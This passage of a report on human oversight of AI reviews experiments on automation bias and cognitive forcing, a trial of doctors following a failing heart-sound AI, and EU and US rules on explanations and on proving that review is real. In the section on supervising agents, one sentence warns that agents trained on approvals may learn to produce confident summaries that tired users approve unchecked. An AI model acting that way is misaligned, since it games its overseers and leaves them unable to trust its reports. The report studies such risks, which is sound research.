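| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers at the time. But people who got a recommendation learned no more than from feedback alone, even if they answered before seeing it. People who got only the explanation learned significantly more, and a repeat of the third experiment with 270 people gave the same result. As in the earlier experiment, people with a high need for cognition gained more (0.39 compared with 0.26).

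The result for answering before seeing the AI's answer is surprising, since that step had reduced overreliance in the 2021 study. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may lead people to think harder about what they already know and then accept or reject the AI's answer without adding the new information to their own knowledge. If so, an analyst who decides first may become less likely to follow the AI's mistakes without improving her own judgement.

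The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, so the experiments can't show whether removing the recommendation helps people catch errors. The explanations were also unusually easy to use. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" nearly answers the question, and the same fact applies to the next meal. An analyst given a SHAP chart without the score would have far more to work out.

In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, people who had to work out for themselves which price the evidence supported rejected far more of the AI's correct answers. Another objection, from Miller, is that hiding the recommendation still leaves people with reasons for only one answer, the AI's. His evaluative AI adds evidence about the alternatives.

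### Partial explanations and other later tests

A partial explanation leaves out some information for the operator to find. For the card payment, the screen might read, "Two facts about this account raised the score. One is its age." The analyst then has to look through the account for the other. De Jong and colleagues proposed such explanations in 2025 as a form of cognitive forcing.

The results are only moderately encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that people who saw part of an AI's solution relied on its wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but that the complete solution worked even better. The effort of checking may explain this. In the maze experiments, half a route would have been harder to check than a whole one, and the wall that showed the answer was wrong might have been in the other half. *Open Questions Towards Skill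 Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that de Jong and colleagues, like Buçinca and colleagues, found that the effects varied with need for cognition.

Asking people for their own thoughts seems to engage them more. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), engagement rose significantly when people could enter their own thinking, and also when they saw a visual comparison of human and AI performance. But engaged people can still make the wrong decision, and in the exercise experiment, committing to an answer first did not stop people from overrelying on the AI. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people with a low need for cognition.

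### Doctors with a failing AI

The most worrying result for deciding first comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial that Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026. They examined whether doctors would notice that an AI was failing and stop following it. They tested 48 people in Germany between October 2023 and May 2024. The article calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

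Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while viewing two kinds of picture of each sound. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it was correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

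Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half heard the recording, classified it and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording, so people were right only when they overrode it. The group that decided first did so 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

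This is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. The two groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways across the four blocks (p = 0.037). But individual scores in the last block varied so widely that the 12.5-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual standard for significance. The mismatched pictures also make that block hard to interpret, since they could have confused people for reasons unrelated to the AI. The trial is much better evidence for the more modest conclusion that deciding first did not protect patients from a failing AI.

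In the group that decided first, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, and from the second block onwards participants' unaided judgements were more accurate than their final ones. Yet they became less confident in their unaided judgements as the AI got worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to mistakenly doubt themselves instead of the AI.

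Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer lets operators notice a disagreement, but it doesn't help them work out who is right. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a person who had already spotted the rice could see that the AI had missed it. The heart-sound AI gave only its verdict. A doctor who heard a murmur and then read "normal" could replay the recording, but had no reasons to examine. After enough disagreements with an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate, she might reasonably conclude that her hearing was at fault. The AI's answers, which were always wrong by the last block, in effect served as her feedback.

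### Finding out who was right

Outcome feedback gives the operator the correct answer after she decides. It comes too late to change that decision, but over time she can learn when the AI is reliable, when she is, and which reasons tend to accompany the AI's mistakes. A doctor who had learned the true diagnosis after each heart sound would have had ten chances in the last block alone to discover that the AI was failing.

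The evidence that feedback matters comes from a dispute over a much-cited result. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They looked for synergy, meaning that the combination does better than whichever of the two is better alone:

synergy = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation

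Suppose a bank's analysts correctly judge 80% of payments on their own, the model correctly judges 85%, and analysts using the model correctly judge 83%. The model has helped the analysts, but synergy is negative because the bank would have done better with the model alone. On average, the 74 studies found negative synergy. Synergy was positive when people working alone were better than the AI and negative when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence produced positive synergy.

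Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argued that most had given people no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies included outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

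The researchers then compared synergy in experimental conditions with and without feedback. Each range in brackets is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true average if the statistical model is right.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Conditions with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

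Explanations were associated with losses when people got no feedback and with gains when they did, although the true gain could be zero or negative. The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how much to believe them.

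This is an association between studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback within an experiment. Researchers who give feedback may also choose different tasks, recruit different people or use AIs with more recognisable errors, and any of these could account for the gains. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other characteristic of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an unrecorded difference or the combined effect of several differences. Only 24 of the 370 results in the analysis come from combining explanations with feedback, compared with 148 from explanations without feedback.

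The effect of feedback could also be larger than these figures. Most studies reported average performance over the whole session, which mixes people's first attempts with what they could do after learning. In data on individual decisions from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

The meal-comparison experiments give some direct support because they varied what people were told after answering. People learned little from being told only whether they were right, but roughly twice as much when they were also given the relevant fact. Nobody received AI advice on those questions, so the experiments show only that feedback and explanations can work well together, not whether the combination would help an analyst judge a model.

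Feedback is also hard to provide in fraud work. A customer may take weeks to report a payment he didn't make, by which time the analyst has forgotten why she approved it. If she declines a payment, the bank may never find out whether it was genuine, so she learns more about wrong approvals than wrong refusals. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A bank could avoid both problems by having analysts practise on past approved payments whose outcomes it now knows, and showing them the outcome right after each decision. This would take analysts away from live payments, and the practice cases would go out of date as thieves change their methods.

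### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files or making purchases, and may ask its user to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the research on forcing to users who give these approvals. It is a position paper based on earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

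They argue that supervising an agent is harder than checking a single recommendation. The user has to follow a plan, the tools the agent chooses and a long record of intermediate steps, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Extended use may also weaken the skills that supervision requires. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that a tired person will approve without checking.

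Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals are forms of cognitive forcing. Users could record their own view before seeing what the agent recommends, or choose whether and when to see its output. At important moments the software could display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" To save users' attention for the decisions that need it, they suggest having software check whatever doesn't require judgement and grouping related actions for review together. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

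They accept that users may prefer systems without these obstacles, and they don't expect any single measure to be enough. The heart-sound trial, published three months later, supports their caution about one measure, having users record their own view first. Nobody has yet shown that combining these measures works for agents, and the experiments they are based on mostly involved one decision at a time.

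One of their proposals would at least show whether people were checking. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output, count how many the reviewer caught, and respond to misses with a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge staff, and reviewers could learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

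## What laws ask of explanations, and how real review could be shown

The main laws on AI explanations do not require organisations to plant errors to test whether their reviewers catch them. The table covers two EU laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and two sets of US rules, one on refusing credit and one from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it must contain | Must anyone show that it improves decisions? |
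|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | The system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and how to interpret its output | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The operator | Enough to understand, question and override the system | No, though oversight must be "effective" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
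| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | Which personal data the system used, and how | No |
| US Regulation B | The applicant refused credit | The specific, principal reasons | No |
| FDA guidance | The clinician | The basis of the recommendation | No, but some developers may need usability tests |

### The AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, many of them listed in Annex III. The annex includes models that score people's creditworthiness but exempts software for detecting financial fraud. The rules would therefore probably not apply to the bank's payment model, but they would apply to a model that recommends which loans to refuse.

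The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to state how accurate the system was in testing and what could make it less accurate. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article doesn't require a reason beside every recommendation. A provider could perhaps comply by showing only a score and giving good instructions for interpreting it.

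*Article 14* in the Commission's text requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a recommendation and stop the system. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if people miss most of the errors, but the article sets no error rate or test. It requires a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

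In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A provider can warn a loan officer about overreliance, but her employer decides how many applications she has to clear in a day.

The Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to an explanation to people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects. The deployer must give the explanation even if one of its staff made the final decision.

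The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the start of Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

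The right to an explanation in Article 86 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her.

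The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand how it used her data. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

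A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. A fluent paragraph that a language model wrote after the decision would qualify only if it matched what the scoring system did.

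This right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a lender might try to avoid it by having a person approve each refusal. The Court had already made that harder in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score. Whether the lender's staff really review the score therefore affects what the customer can demand.

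US lenders have a narrower duty. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either give specific reasons or explain the right to ask for them. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to describe accurately the factors it used, but not to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" in its letter without adding that it was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

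It accepts two baselines for choosing the reasons, and they can give different answers. Suppose a lender's scorecard has two factors and a pass mark of 40, and an applicant scores 30:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 25 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls 10 points short on income and 2 on residence, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls 12 points short on income and 15 on residence, so residence becomes the main reason. With 20 factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which four factors the applicant reads about.

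If the score is borderline and a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons in the refusal letter must come from both the score and the facts she actually reviewed. This is hard to enforce because an officer can copy the model's reasons into the letter and present them as her own. In Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts, most repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and few mentioned the agent.

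In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on giving reasons when complex algorithms make credit decisions, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give reasons under Regulation B.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In American medicine, an explanation can determine whether software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in 2016, on four conditions. The fourth is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

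The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, recommends describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm and what data it used. It also recommends that the software show relevant patient facts and flag missing or corrupted inputs. The FDA warns against overloading clinicians and wants the most useful information shown first.

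Software for urgent decisions fails this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. This sensibly applies the research on automation bias, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Software that analyses medical images fails a different condition, so even a clear heatmap can't exempt an X-ray classifier.

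The condition concerns clinicians' ability to review the basis, and the guidance leaves open whether they actually review it. Usability testing "in some cases" might show that doctors understand the screen, but not necessarily that they catch wrong advice. In the JAMA trial, clinicians with explanations could still follow a badly biased model.

### Green's criticism, and what reasons are still good for

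Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt an unreliable model, point to the official who approves each decision, and blame her when something goes wrong.

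Green wanted to move the burden from the official to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Later experiments give Green considerable support. In the heart-sound trial, for example, doctors kept following an AI that had stopped working. But oversight doesn't always fail, since the Siemens workers with heatmaps overrode nearly all of a good model's few errors. This variation is a reason to ask for evidence in each case, as Green proposed.

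Explanations can also help the people affected by a decision, whatever the operator does with them. Someone refused a loan may see that the lender used an old address and get it corrected. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

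Stored reasons also help auditors find patterns that a single case would rarely reveal. For example, 10,000 refusals citing length of residence might show that a lender is turning away recent immigrants. This works only if the reasons reflect how the model made its decisions, and a dishonest developer can make LIME and SHAP charts look harmless.

Giving reasons can also be justified even if it never corrects an error. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) considers people whose court cases involve AI. Being able to contest a decision helps correct mistakes, but on some theories of justice it also respects the person's dignity, whereas a court that gives no reasons treats the person as somebody to be processed.

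These replies justify giving explanations to the people affected, but they don't show that the operator is a safeguard. Contesting a decision also requires somebody to reconsider it properly. If the complaint goes to a second official who has the same score and chart, Green's objection applies to her too.

### Explained court rulings and fewer appeals

To test how explanations affect people who lose in court, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine a court ruling against them with AI assistance. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales.

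| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Even with an explanation, people leaned towards appealing, since 4 is the middle of the scale. They were imagining the ruling, so someone facing a real loss might behave differently.

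The researchers present the result as a benefit. Marius Claudy, one of them, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. If a ruling is right, an appeal costs both sides money and delays other cases, so a loser who accepts the ruling after a proper explanation is better off. An earlier experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) likewise found that people who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest.

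The same result is alarming if the ruling is wrong. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the losers appeal. If explanations lower that share to 40% for right and wrong rulings alike, the court avoids 90 appeals against right rulings, but ten people with sound cases also give up. An explanation that helped people judge their own case would discourage those with weak cases much more than those with sound ones. The reported results don't separate right rulings from wrong ones, so we can't tell whether that happened.

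Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship. This supports the argument from dignity. It also suggests that a courteous explanation with no useful content might reassure people nearly as well as an informative one. A placebo group could have tested this.

### Evidence that review is real

If a regulator asks the bank to prove that its analysts really review payments, the easiest figure to produce is how often they agree with the model, but that figure is almost useless. For example, two teams might each review 1,000 payments, with a model that is correct on 850 of them. One team investigates properly, while the other overrides every tenth recommendation, whatever is in the file.

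| | Careful team | Every-tenth team |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 850 | 840 | 765 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 150 | 90 | 15 |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 90% |
| Correct final decisions | 93% | 78% |

Both teams agree with the model 90% of the time, but the careful team catches six times as many of its errors. The other team's accuracy is below the 85% it would get by accepting every output. A regulator who required a minimum override rate would accept both teams, because they override the model equally often.

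The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record overrides and analyse patterns of disagreement. The bank should also split the overrides by whether the model was right, as the reliance measures do. It often can't do this for live payments, because it may never learn whether a payment it declined was genuine.

Seeded cases solve that problem. The bank can add old payments with known outcomes to the analysts' queue, including some that the model got wrong. Real mistakes are better than reversed recommendations because they come with the explanation the model produced. If the bank changed "approve" to "decline", the reasons on the screen might no longer fit, which would reveal the error. The bank should also seed correct recommendations, or analysts could pass the test by rejecting everything.

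A handful of seeded errors won't be enough to estimate precisely how often analysts catch them. If analysts catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. Even these ranges assume the cases are independent, which isn't quite true if the same few analysts review all of them.

The bank also needs an arm without explanations, to isolate what the explanation adds. The test would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the override rate from 50% to 60%. Relying on the model's natural errors would take around 2,600 payments per arm, so seeding errors saves a lot of work.

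A placebo arm, like those in the fraud trial, would show whether the content of the explanation matters. It belongs in a test on past payments, since nobody should risk a real customer's money on invented reasons. Provided that analysts follow right recommendations about equally often in each arm, the bank can compare how often they override wrong ones:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Real explanations beat both placebos and no explanation | The content helps analysts catch errors |
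| Real explanations and placebos do equally well, and both beat no explanation | The extra pause or attention helps, and the content doesn't |
| All three do equally well | The explanation isn't helping analysts catch errors |
| Real explanations do worst | The reasons are persuading analysts to accept errors |

Usage logs can show what an analyst did before each decision, such as whether she opened the login history or the customer's messages. They are better at disproving review than proving it. If an analyst approved 200 refusals in ten minutes without opening a file, the bank can't credibly claim that she examined the basis for each one. The logs should cover the underlying records as well as the explanation panel, since an analyst who goes straight to the evidence may be checking more carefully than one who reads the model's reasons.

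The bank should decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. If analysts catch only 15 of 150 errors, more training or a different display might help, and the bank can run the test again. Until the result improves, it should judge whether the model would be safe to use with nobody checking it.
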